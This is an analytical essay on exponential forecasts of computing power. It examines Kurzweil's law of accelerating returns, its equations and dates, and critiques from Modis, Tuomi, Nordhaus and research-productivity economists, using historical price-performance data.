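# Exponential forecasts of computing and the place of values in techno-optimist futurism

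## What the forecasts say and where they came from

Exponential forecasts of computing are predictions that computing power will keep multiplying and that machines will become more intelligent than people as a result. Mathematicians, engineers and novelists have made such forecasts since the 1960s. The best known come from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, who expects computers to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He expects people to have merged with them by 2045, in what he calls the singularity, a period of change too fast for unaided humans to follow. He also expects the change to be good for people on the whole, and many of his critics object more to that expectation than to his calculations.

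### The shapes of growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period. It grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time is constant. In double exponential growth, the growth rate grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then levels off at a limit.

In the table below, all four quantities start at 1. The linear one gains 1 per period, and the exponential one doubles. The double exponential doubles once in the first period, and the number of doublings per period then rises by 20 percent each period. The S-curve grows almost as fast as the exponential at first, then levels off as it approaches 100.

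| Period | Linear | S-curve | Exponential | Double exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 14 | 16 | 41 |
| 6 | 7 | 39 | 64 | 975 |
| 8 | 9 | 72 | 256 | about 92,600 |
| 10 | 11 | 91 | 1,024 | about 65 million |

The S-curve and the exponential are nearly the same up to period 4. Someone with only those early measurements, with a little error in them, could not tell which curve the data followed. By period 10 the two curves differ by a factor of eleven.

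Forecasters usually draw these curves on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the gap between 1 and 10 is as wide as the gap between 10 and 100. An exponential grows by the same ratio in each period, so it appears as a straight line. A quantity that starts at $x_0$ and multiplies by $b$ each period equals $x_0 b^t$ after $t$ periods, and its logarithm, $\log x_0 + t \log b$, rises by $\log b$ each period. A double exponential still bends upward on this scale, and an S-curve flattens out.

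Kurzweil has described the growth in his data as double exponential at one time and exponential at another. In 2001, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he plotted the price-performance (calculations per second for a fixed sum of money) of 49 calculators and computers and reported that the line curved upward even on a logarithmic scale. In 2024 he told the American radio programme Science Friday that the record was "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". The difference affects any date he derives from the curve, because a double exponential reaches every milestone sooner.

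Kurzweil thinks most people get the future wrong because they extend the recent past in a straight line, a habit he calls the "intuitive linear" view. The mistake is easy to make because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he describes a lake whose lily pads double every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1 percent of the water and goes on holiday. While he is away, the pads double seven times, a 128-fold increase, and he returns to find the lake completely covered and the fish dead.

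The lily pad parable is a good one, but it also helps the sceptics, because the pads stop spreading when they reach the shore. It also shows what is wrong with a phrase Kurzweil likes, the "knee of the curve", meaning the stage where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. An exponential has no such point, because the apparent bend moves when the vertical scale changes and disappears on a logarithmic scale. The lake owner is in trouble at a particular moment only because the lake has a particular size. A knee in computing likewise has to be defined by comparison with something outside the curve, which for Kurzweil is the human brain.

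In mathematics, "singularity" can mean a point where a value grows beyond every finite limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. Neither an exponential nor the double exponential in the table reaches such a point at any date. Kurzweil uses the word to make a claim about what humans can keep up with. He acknowledges that growth rates at the singularity will be finite and writes that they will only look infinite to people whose minds have stayed as they are.

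### From coal to computers

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this form of argument to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general from the rate at which coal extraction doubled, and he later extended the law to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, meaning a vertical line on an ordinary graph. Like Adams, Kurzweil starts from one quantity that doubles regularly, in his case calculations per dollar, and then treats it as a measure of progress as a whole. The second step needs at least as much defence as the first.

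The term "singularity" entered the discussion through John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the first electronic computers. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled that the two of them had once discussed how technology kept advancing faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The words are Ulam's summary of the conversation, though writers usually attribute them to von Neumann.

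Two publications from 1965 gave the idea a growth rate and a mechanism. Gordon Moore, a chip engineer who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years. The observation became known as Moore's law, and it applies only to components on chips. I. J. Good, a British statistician, reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore start a runaway sequence of improvements, which he called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Kurzweil uses the passage as an epigraph in his 2005 book but leaves out the proviso.

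Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, attached the word "singularity" to Good's mechanism. According to Fisher and Severini, his 1983 article was the first published claim that a technological singularity was inevitable. Vinge thought people could be more certain of the event than of the technical route to it, which he believed nobody could yet predict. In a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, he named three forces behind it: the steady acceleration of technology, an intelligence explosion, and competition. Competition was the new one. Vinge thought a superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field) would be so valuable to its owners that people would do anything to build it first. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

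The roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children* (1988) between Vinge's two papers. He extended Moore's curve back to machines built before the chip and forward to future machines, compared the result with an estimate of the brain's computing power, and concluded that supercomputers would reach human level by about 2010. This made the forecast a calculation that readers could check and repeat by finding the year when the trend would reach the target.

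As an inventor in the 1970s, Kurzweil decided that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. He began to chart components and prices so that he could design products for the market that would exist when they were ready. By the 1980s he was using the charts to forecast technology in general. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he proposed the law of accelerating returns, the claim that each stage of technology speeds up the next, so that progress is at least exponential. His 2001 essay and 2005 book developed the idea, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) updated it.

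Kurzweil mainly added an answer to the S-curve objection to the forecasts of Moore and Moravec. He agrees that each technology levels off, and in 2001 he wrote that Moore's law itself would end by 2019. But he argues that when one technology runs out, another takes over and starts a steeper curve, as transistors did after vacuum tubes, so that the successive S-curves add up to continued exponential growth. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extends this pattern to the whole history of the universe, making Moore's law a short segment of a curve that began with the Big Bang. He divides that history into six epochs, which run from atoms through DNA, brains and technology to the merger of people with machines, and end with intelligence spreading through the cosmos. Readers who find the hardware argument reasonable often don't accept this larger story, and several critics have called it religious.

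### The two dates

Kurzweil's two main forecasts are that a computer will reach human-level intelligence in 2029 and that the singularity will follow in 2045. His test for human-level intelligence is whether the computer can pass for a human in conversation, as Alan Turing proposed in 1950. When Science Friday asked him in 2024 whether the singularity might come before 2045, he answered, "I'm sticking with that prediction". He thought human-level intelligence would probably arrive before 2029.

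Kurzweil still seems to hold to both dates, 2029 and 2045. The Romanian news agency Mediafax gives them as his predictions in a report that was online in October 2026, but it relies on his 2024 book, not a new interview. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes an undated episode of the podcast *Moonshots*, in which he said that he had named 2029 in 1999 and "I still predict 2029". He also disagreed with Elon Musk, who he said expected 2026. His remarks in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026) contain no dates, but he repeats that human thought will expand exponentially through machines.

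Kurzweil was long known for predicting early dates, but his date for the singularity is now later than those of several heads of AI companies. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that Musk declared in January 2026 that the singularity had begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed in July, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund the same in October. Most of the disagreement is about what "singularity" means. Clark took his definition from Vinge, as the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that people struggle to follow. This has arguably started. Kurzweil's singularity includes the merger of human and machine intelligence, which nobody claims has happened. Vinge also thought that human models of the world would fail at the singularity, whereas Kurzweil believes that people can already say a good deal about life after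 it.

### Six claims in a row

The full optimistic forecast consists of six claims:

1. Computing power grows exponentially.
2. The growth will continue for decades.
3. It will bring computers to the capacity of a human brain.
4. Machines will then surpass people in nearly every field.
5. People will merge with the machines.
6. The outcome will be good.

A forecast of this form is less likely to hold than any one of its claims. If someone gives each claim a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 percent. But not all of the later claims depend on the earlier ones. A machine could surpass people at most tasks without matching the brain's raw capacity, and it could do so without anyone merging with it.

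The claims also differ in kind. Measurements can settle the first. The second is an extrapolation, and the third depends on an estimate of what a brain does. The fourth depends on software as well as hardware. The fifth is partly a matter of what people will want, and the sixth is a value judgement, which data on computing speeds cannot establish.

Critics therefore attack different claims in the forecast and may agree with each other on very little. Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer who turned to brain research, objects to the second and fourth claims, arguing that self-improving machines would run into limits on how big and fast computers can be. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune printed beside Kurzweil, objects to the fifth. She warns that after enough enhancement, the person who remains may no longer be you. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, accepted most of the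 technical forecast in a 2000 essay and was horrified by it. He called for relinquishment, the deliberate decision not to develop a technology because of its dangers. Kurzweil disagreed with Joy about what to do, but recalls in his 2001 essay that on panels he usually ended up defending Joy against experts who thought the dangerous machines were a century away.

Three terms for attitudes to technology recur in these disputes. Techno-optimism is the view that technology plays a key part in making the good prevail over the bad, and it supports the sixth claim. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed their biological limits, so transhumanists treat the fifth claim as a goal rather than a prediction. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. A determinist will find the second claim easy to believe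 and see little point in Joy's proposal.

People can hold any of these views without the others. Vinge thought the singularity inevitable but was far from sure that humans would benefit from it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and prominent transhumanist, treats a "posthuman" future as likely but not certain, because it requires that present trends continue and that superintelligence is possible. Fisher and Severini call Bostrom's position weak transformationalism and Vinge's strong. They also call Kurzweil's strong, since he writes of the singularity as humanity's destiny. But Kurzweil does not treat the sixth claim as guaranteed in the same way. He calls the coming period "neither utopian nor dystopian" and writes that it will also amplify people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations.

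## The law of accelerating returns as a mathematical model

Kurzweil expects the growth of computing to continue for decades and cites the law of accelerating returns as the reason. He put the law into equations in his 2001 essay and again in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Both versions describe a feedback loop in which better computers help engineers learn how to build still better ones.

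### From feedback to a double exponential

The model starts with computing power, $V$, measured in calculations per second per unit of cost, and "world knowledge", $W$, meaning knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil makes two assumptions about them:

$$V = c_1 W \qquad\qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

The first makes computing power proportional to knowledge. The second makes the speed at which knowledge accumulates, $dW/dt$, proportional to computing power. Substituting the first into the second gives

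$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c_1 c_2 W, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = W_0\, e^{c_1 c_2 t}$$

where $W_0$ is the knowledge at the start. Knowledge grows exponentially, doubling every $\ln 2/(c_1 c_2)$ years, and computing power grows in step with it.

Kurzweil thought his data showed something faster. By his reckoning, price-performance doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end. To make the doubling time shrink, he adds spending on computing, $N$, and assumes that it also grows exponentially, as $N = c_3 e^{c_4 t}$. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to spending times computing power:

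$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 N V = c_1 c_2 c_3\, e^{c_4 t}\, W$$

To solve this, divide both sides by $W$. The left side becomes the growth rate of $W$, which is the same as the rate of change of its logarithm:

$$\frac{d(\ln W)}{dt} = c_1 c_2 c_3\, e^{c_4 t}$$

Integrating from time 0 to time $t$ gives

$$W = W_0 \exp\left[\frac{c_1 c_2 c_3}{c_4}\left(e^{c_4 t} - 1\right)\right]$$

This solution has one exponential inside another, so it is a true double exponential. The appendix omits the $-1$, which only changes the meaning of $W_0$.

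The 2001 essay starts from the same assumptions but reaches a different formula, a constant times $(C^{at})^{bt}$. Kurzweil also calls this a double exponential, but it isn't one, because raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals $C^{abt^2}$. Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential rises by the same percentage. The essay's formula would be right if spending grew linearly from zero.

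The slip doesn't affect the essay's dates, because they don't depend on the derivation. Kurzweil takes them from a separate curve, a true double exponential that he fitted to the price-performance of real machines.

Kurzweil calls it conservative to assume that computing power is proportional to knowledge, because innovations multiply one another's effects. A better circuit and a better processor design together yield more than the sum of their separate gains. But if every addition to knowledge multiplied computing power by a fixed factor, the equation would become $dW/dt = C^W$, and knowledge would be infinite by $t = 1/\ln C$. Knowledge also becomes infinite in finite time under $dW/dt = W^{\varphi}$ whenever $\varphi$ is greater than 1. Kurzweil rejects these versions because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential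 matches his data.

Those reasons are sensible, but they mean he chose the equation partly for its result. The equation shows that feedback could produce the curve he drew, but it isn't independent evidence that the curve will continue.

### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil applies the law to technology in general as well as to computers. His best-known version of the claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He bases it on an estimate that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Adding up a rate that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years gives

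$$\int_0^{100} 2^{t/10}\,dt = \frac{10}{\ln 2}\left(2^{10} - 1\right) \approx 14{,}800 \text{ years}$$

With smooth growth, the total reaches 20,000 only if the doubling speeds up, and Kurzweil writes that the rate of acceleration is growing. A simpler explanation is that he applied the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. The decades then contribute 20, 40, 80 and so on, for a total of 20,460 years of progress. The same method gives his figure of 25 calendar years for a century's worth of progress, since 20 plus 40 plus half of 80 is 100. With smooth doubling, it would take 30 years.

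In the 2005 book, Kurzweil writes that the world will make twenty years of progress in fourteen years and then the same again in only seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that this reasoning soon becomes absurd. It would if each step took half as long as the one before, because all the steps together would take 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the steps shrink more slowly than that. The third twenty years of progress would take about four and a half years and the fourth about three and a half, and the total time would keep growing without limit.

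The arithmetic matters less than how a "year of progress" is measured, since even 14,800 such years in a century would be astonishing. Calculations per second are easy to count, but nobody has a measure of progress that applies equally to the steam engine and the World Wide Web. Kurzweil's evidence for the ten-year doubling is the spacing of major historical events, which are much harder to count than calculations.

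### The appeal to evolution

In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) argues that technology accelerates because it is a form of evolution. In his account, each stage of an evolutionary process creates more capable methods, which then produce the next stage. DNA gave living things a way to record successful designs. Much later, evolution produced a species that could make tools, and its engineers now use computers to design computers.

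Kurzweil says that "order" grows exponentially, and he defines order as information that fits a purpose. In living things the purpose is survival, and in a program that trades shares it is making money. He answers the objection from physics that disorder cannot decrease in a closed system by pointing out that evolution takes place in an open system and draws its variety from the disorder around it.

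Kurzweil also responds to the objection that every exponential runs out of resources, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run out of food. He argues that an evolving technology depends on its own accumulated order and on the variety of its surroundings, both of which he calls "relatively unbounded".

The feedback Kurzweil describes is real, but feedback alone doesn't determine how fast a process grows. To say that order grows exponentially, he also needs a way to measure order, and he doesn't provide one. Counting bits of information won't work, because he says a simpler theory may contain more order than a complicated one. The computer industry also needs engineers, factories and money as well as ideas. If each advance takes more engineers than the last, the feedback can weaken even though knowledge keeps accumulating.

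### How much research each advance takes

Economists have studied this problem with an equation much like Kurzweil's. In many of their models, long-run growth equals the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate of knowledge is $c_1 c_2 N$, where spending, $N$, replaces the number of researchers and the constant $c_1 c_2$ replaces their productivity.

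A more general equation lets productivity depend on how much people already know:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c\,N\,W^{\varphi}$$

The exponent $\varphi$ measures how much existing knowledge helps researchers find more. Kurzweil assumes it is exactly 1. The table gives the result for other values when research effort, $N$, grows exponentially.

| Value of $\varphi$ | Growth of knowledge |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Settles into ordinary exponential growth |
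| Exactly 1 | Double exponential |
| Above 1 | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

The double exponential requires $\varphi$ to be exactly 1. If $\varphi$ is even slightly below 1, the growth rate eventually settles at $n/(1-\varphi)$, where $n$ is the growth rate of research effort. Kurzweil considers values above 1 in his appendix, but none below it.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how research productivity changes over time. For each industry or product, they took a record of steady improvement and divided its growth rate by the research effort behind it. They generally estimated that effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. For chips, they used Moore's law and found that maintaining the two-year doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

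Research productivity in the semiconductor industry therefore fell by about 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a report on an earlier version of the paper. At that rate, it halves about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues estimate that it halves about every 13 years for the American economy overall. They also found declines in the other industries, products and firms they studied, and conclude that exponential growth continues only because growing research effort offsets falling productivity.

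These figures are a serious problem for Kurzweil's equation. If growth were proportional to effort, as he assumes, an 18-fold increase in research would have cut the doubling time for chips from two years to about six weeks. Instead, the doubling time stayed roughly the same. Chip density grew steadily by about 35 percent a year while research effort grew by 6.8 percent, which implies that $\varphi$ is about 0.8. Existing knowledge helped a great deal, but not enough to make growth accelerate.

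Kurzweil's own history of computing supports the same conclusion. The doubling time fell from three years to one over the century, so the growth rate tripled. Spending rose far more than threefold, from a handful of projects in the 1940s to, by his estimate, over a trillion dollars a year by 2005. For $\varphi$ below 1, the economists' equation predicts the straight line he described to Science Friday in 2024.

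The economists' approach also faces objections. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions why anyone should treat exponential growth as normal. It counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times denser. The next doubling will therefore add 32 million times as much density as the first did, so it is not surprising that it takes more researchers. Measured by density added, each researcher now achieves nearly two million times as much as before.

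This complaint about the phrase "harder to find" is fair, but it doesn't help Kurzweil, whose model is about proportional growth. He could more fairly argue that chip density is only one part of price-performance, which also improves through better circuit design and algorithms. The exponent for computing as a whole may therefore differ from the one for chips. Nintil, a research blog that criticises the paper's method, also mentions a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that found the same pattern outside the United States.

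With $\varphi$ at 0.8, growth stays exponential only as long as research effort grows exponentially. If effort levelled off, knowledge would eventually grow as the fifth power of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last. This is one reason forecasters care whether machines can do research themselves.

### Modis and the ceiling

Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, thinks that growth doesn't merely slow down but always has a ceiling. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from the logistic equation, which biologists use for rabbits in a fenced field:

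$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \alpha X\left(1 - \frac{X}{M}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad X = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-\alpha(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $M$ is the ceiling, $\alpha$ sets the steepness and $t_0$ is the midpoint. Growth depends on both how much has already happened and how much room is left. Early on, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1, so growth is almost exactly exponential. Modis gives the example of total American oil production, which an exponential fitted about as well as an S-curve from 1859 to 1951. The two curves diverged only after that.

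He then works out how much growth is left once an S-curve visibly departs from an exponential. When an S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 percent above it, which he considers enough to tell them apart. At that point the ceiling is only seven or eight times the current level. From oil, transistor counts and world population, he concludes that Kurzweil's "knee" comes at 7 to 13 percent of the ceiling. So at most about 14-fold growth would remain, far too little for a singularity.

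This argument depends on knowing where the knee is, and Modis admits that the choice of where to place it is subjective. If computing is at 0.001 percent of its ceiling, people may already notice large effects while nearly all of the growth is still to come. Modis has also predicted ceilings that growth later passed.

Kurzweil replies that Modis is right about each technology but wrong about how one technology follows another. As one method matures, companies put money into its successor, which is usually already in use in some niche. Around 1960, engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller and still keep a vacuum inside them, but by then transistors had a strong market in portable radios. In his 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil said that adding more machines to his graphs reveals a "cascade" of S-curves.

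A cascade produces exponential growth only if new technologies keep arriving at regular intervals and keep bringing equally large proportional gains. If each technology raises the ceiling by a factor $R$ and a new one arrives every $T$ years, the overall trend grows as $R^{t/T}$. A thousandfold gain every 15 years amounts to one doubling every year and a half. If the next technology brings only a hundredfold gain in 15 years, the doubling time rises to about two years and three months. New technologies met these conditions several times in the twentieth century, but the logistic equation does not imply that they will do so again.

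Modis, who has published on such cascades since 1994, replies in *There will be no singularity* (2011) that growth is slow between one S-curve and the next. In his 2012 chapter he adds that a larger S-curve encloses the whole sequence, so the cascade also has a ceiling. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries and Italy built its railways in three waves, and both sequences eventually levelled off.

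But the supply of stable elements is finite, and a country needs only so many railways, whereas the limit for computing is much less clear. Kurzweil accepts that there is one, set by how much computation matter and energy can support, and wrote in 2001 that it would become an issue within a couple of centuries. So both men expect an S-curve eventually, but they disagree about whether its ceiling is close enough to matter this century.

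### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil's case for acceleration beyond computing rests largely on a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". Its horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and its vertical axis shows the time until the next event, both on logarithmic scales. The points, which run from the origin of life to the personal computer, fall close to a straight line.

Lanier (2000) asked in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curve he wanted. Kurzweil answered in his 2005 book with fifteen lists of key events from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. All fifteen lists show the same trend.

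Modis collected those lists himself, and he trusts them less than Kurzweil does. He says only twelve of the fifteen were independent. One consisted of his own guesses, and another reached him without dates, so he supplied the dates himself. One source was a biology professor's class assignment posted on the internet. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates. Modis combined the 302 events into 28 clusters, and the clusters still became more frequent towards the present.

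He also suggests that the trend may come from memory. People remember recent events better than distant ones, so any list will be crowded near the time it was written. If the number of events people remember per year is inversely proportional to how long ago they happened, the gaps between events grow in proportion to the events' age, and the chart shows a straight line even if nothing has sped up. A historian drawing the chart in 1700 would have seen events crowding towards 1700. Combining fifteen lists can't remove this bias if they were all compiled at about the same time.

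If each gap between events on the chart is half the time left before some date, infinitely many events fit in before that date. This is hyperbolic growth, which, unlike a double exponential, reaches a mathematical singularity. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes the series this way. On Kurzweil's chart, the date at which events pile up is the present, whenever that is. The chart therefore doesn't show the same kind of growth as his model of computing.

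Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) objected that the chart stopped about thirty years early, extended the line to 2005, and found that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) answered a similar criticism by Kevin Kelly. He replied that nobody can validly extend the line in this way and that the chart shows only that change has accelerated. This answers the objection about weekly inventions, but if the line can't be extended, it can't support a forecast either.

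Modis fitted an exponential and an S-curve to the events and used them to predict new milestones. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reports that the exponential predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none appeared, while the S-curve predicts the next one around 2033. He counts this as evidence for the S-curve. But he also decides what qualifies as a milestone, and someone else might count the rise of modern AI as one that came too early for his curve.

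### Telling the curves apart

Computing is a better test than history because its growth rate can be measured. On an S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A technology that initially doubles every two years will take about 2.3 years per doubling at 13 percent of its ceiling and four years at 50 percent.

A falling growth rate would immediately count against the double exponential. It wouldn't settle the argument about ceilings, because a pause between two technologies initially looks the same as the approach to a final limit. Modis expects such pauses to last about as long as the growth before them, which for computing could mean twenty years. Kurzweil's account allows an earlier check. If he is right, a successor should already be working in some niche before the old technology reaches its limit.

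Kurzweil treats shorter technology cycles as a sign of acceleration. In Modis's model, cycles also get shorter after the larger S-curve passes its midpoint, but each one brings a smaller gain. Modis imagines a loading-dock worker who sees the names on computer boxes change three times as often as before and concludes that the technology is about 87 percent exhausted. That conclusion holds only if there is a larger S-curve, which is the point in dispute. The gain in speed from each computer to the next would be better evidence of whether progress is slowing.

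Anyone measuring the growth rate should also measure the research effort behind it. If computing keeps doubling on schedule while its research budget also keeps doubling, Kurzweil's straight line and the economists' falling research productivity both describe it correctly. Their predictions differ when the budget stops growing, because the economists' equation then predicts that the doublings will slow down, even if the technology is nowhere near a physical limit.

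## What the computing data show, from 1900 to 2026

Kurzweil's evidence that computing follows a double exponential comes from 49 well-known calculators and computers. For each one, he calculated how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, after adjusting for inflation.

The machines belong to five successive technologies. The earliest are electromechanical, like the calculators that processed the American census of 1890. Relay machines followed, such as one that British codebreakers used in the Second World War, and then vacuum-tube machines, such as the computer CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election. Transistor computers supported the first space launches, and integrated circuits ran the personal computer on which Kurzweil dictated his 2001 essay. Moore's law describes only the last of the five. Kurzweil prefers price-performance to transistor counts because it also reflects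 improvements in design, such as starting one instruction before the previous one has finished.

### The fitted curve

The essay gives a formula that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century data. If $C$ is the number of calculations per second that 1,000 dollars buys, then

$$\log_{10} C = 6.00\left(\frac{20.40}{6.00}\right)^{(\text{year}-1900)/100} - 11.00$$

In 1900 the exponent is zero, so the logarithm is −5, and $1,000 buys one calculation every 100,000 seconds, or a little over a day. In 2000 the exponent is 1 and the logarithm is 9.4, so $1,000 buys about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The table shows how the doubling time shrinks along the curve.

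| Year | Calculations per second per 1,000 dollars | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | $1.1 \times 10^{16}$ | 11 months |
| 2026 | $1.1 \times 10^{17}$ | 10.5 months |

Everything after 2000 is a forecast, in which Kurzweil also counts a different kind of calculation. He assumes that computers will mostly perform the simple calculations of a neural network, a program loosely modelled on connected brain cells. He estimates that these cost at least 100 times less than ordinary calculations, which he equates with about six years of progress. A comparison with today's hardware therefore has to consider both kinds of calculation.

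### Tuomi's objections

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi checked the popular versions of Moore's law against industry figures and concluded that the law "never was valid". Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. If the number had doubled every 18 months, as people often claim, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than it did. Doubling every two years would have given it only 10 million more, but the actual doubling time varied. Tuomi found that it was about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after Intel introduced the 386 family, and 54 months across three generations of Pentium chips.

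Transistor counts then rose quickly again, largely because Intel began putting memory on the same chip as the processor. In 1998 it released a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors, and a couple of months later it released a version with 19 million, where the additional transistors were memory.

Tuomi also points out that anyone drawing such a chart has to decide which year to assign to each chip. A 16-kilobit memory chip was available in 1976, but a chart based on shipment volume might place it in 1983. With a two-year doubling time, that seven-year difference amounts to a factor of about 11. A chart-maker can therefore make an uneven trend look much straighter by choosing dates.

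He objects more fundamentally to measures of computing power, because a computer's power depends on the task and the standard tests keep changing. In the early 1990s, manufacturers learned to tune their compilers, the software that translates programs into machine code, so that their machines did especially well on the test programs. More speed doesn't always help the user either. Moore himself complained that many things took longer on his new computer with Windows 95 than they had with older software on a machine with less than a third of the clock speed.

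Kurzweil expects each technology to level off and doesn't rely on transistor counts, so their irregularity doesn't refute him. Tuomi's evidence on prices is more relevant. By the early 1990s, most estimates by economists showed computer prices, adjusted for quality, falling by 20 to 30 percent a year. Tuomi calculated that prices would halve every 45 months at the lower rate and every 32 months at the higher one, far slower than the 18 months in the popular version of Moore's law.

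These conversions contain an arithmetic error. A price that falls by 20 percent a year halves in about 37 months, and one that falls by 30 percent a year halves in about 23. Tuomi's figures are the doubling times for growth of 20 or 30 percent a year. The corrected halving times are closer to the 18-month claim but still longer.

The same price data partly support Kurzweil's claim of acceleration. Tuomi cites estimates that desktop computer prices fell 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, then 34 percent a year, and then 41 percent a year in the late 1990s. Prices therefore halved every 42 months in the first period and every 16 months in the last.

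### Two centuries of calculation

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, assembled a larger record, with 253 devices from the abacus to the computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is that of a person who, working by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. By 2006, machines had about two trillion times that power, and the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion.

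Nordhaus had to combine several measures, from adding-machine speeds to modern test suites, so he checked whether the combined series had drifted. A colleague timed a 1.7-gigahertz personal computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By this test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion in the series. The agreement is good evidence on arithmetic speed, but it doesn't address Tuomi's point that computers now do many other things.

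It also helps explain why Nordhaus finds faster progress than the price studies Tuomi used. Those studies track the price of whole computers, much of which pays for things other than computing. In late 2005, a Dell desktop that cost 809 dollars contained a 218-dollar processor. The rest of the price covered disk drives, ports, software, assembly and the case, whose prices probably fell more slowly. Kurzweil asks about the cost of calculation, so Nordhaus's series is the better guide.

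The next table converts Nordhaus's estimated rates of price decline into doubling times and compares them with those from Kurzweil's formula at the middle of each period.

| Period | Doubling time in Nordhaus's data | Doubling time in Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 18 months | 27 months |
| 1955–1965 | 20 months | 24 months |
| 1965–1975 | 23 months | 21 months |
| 1975–1985 | 39 months | 18 months |
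| 1985–1995 | 11 months | 16 months |
| 1995–2006 | 14 months | 14 months |

The growth rate in Kurzweil's formula was about right when he published it, but the data don't show the smooth acceleration that the formula describes. Progress slowed for four decades after 1945, sped up sharply around 1985 and then slowed a little. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown before 1985. From 1945 to 2006, price-performance doubled about every 18 months on average.

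Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree much more about the period before 1945. Nordhaus finds almost no downward trend in the price of computing until then, and his statistical test dates the change in trend to about 1944. Kurzweil's formula implies that price-performance rose about 25,000-fold between 1900 and 1945, whereas Nordhaus's typical cost fell only about sixfold between the late nineteenth century and the 1940s. Part of the difference may be because Nordhaus includes operating costs as well as the price of the machine. He also warns of large errors in the early data. Of the 32 pre-1940 technologies he examined, only 12 had reasonably reliable figures for both price and performance.

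The early machines give Kurzweil's curve much of its upward bend. If price-performance was nearly flat until the 1940s and then grew exponentially, a smooth curve through both periods would bend upwards and might look like a double exponential, even though the growth rate had changed only once.

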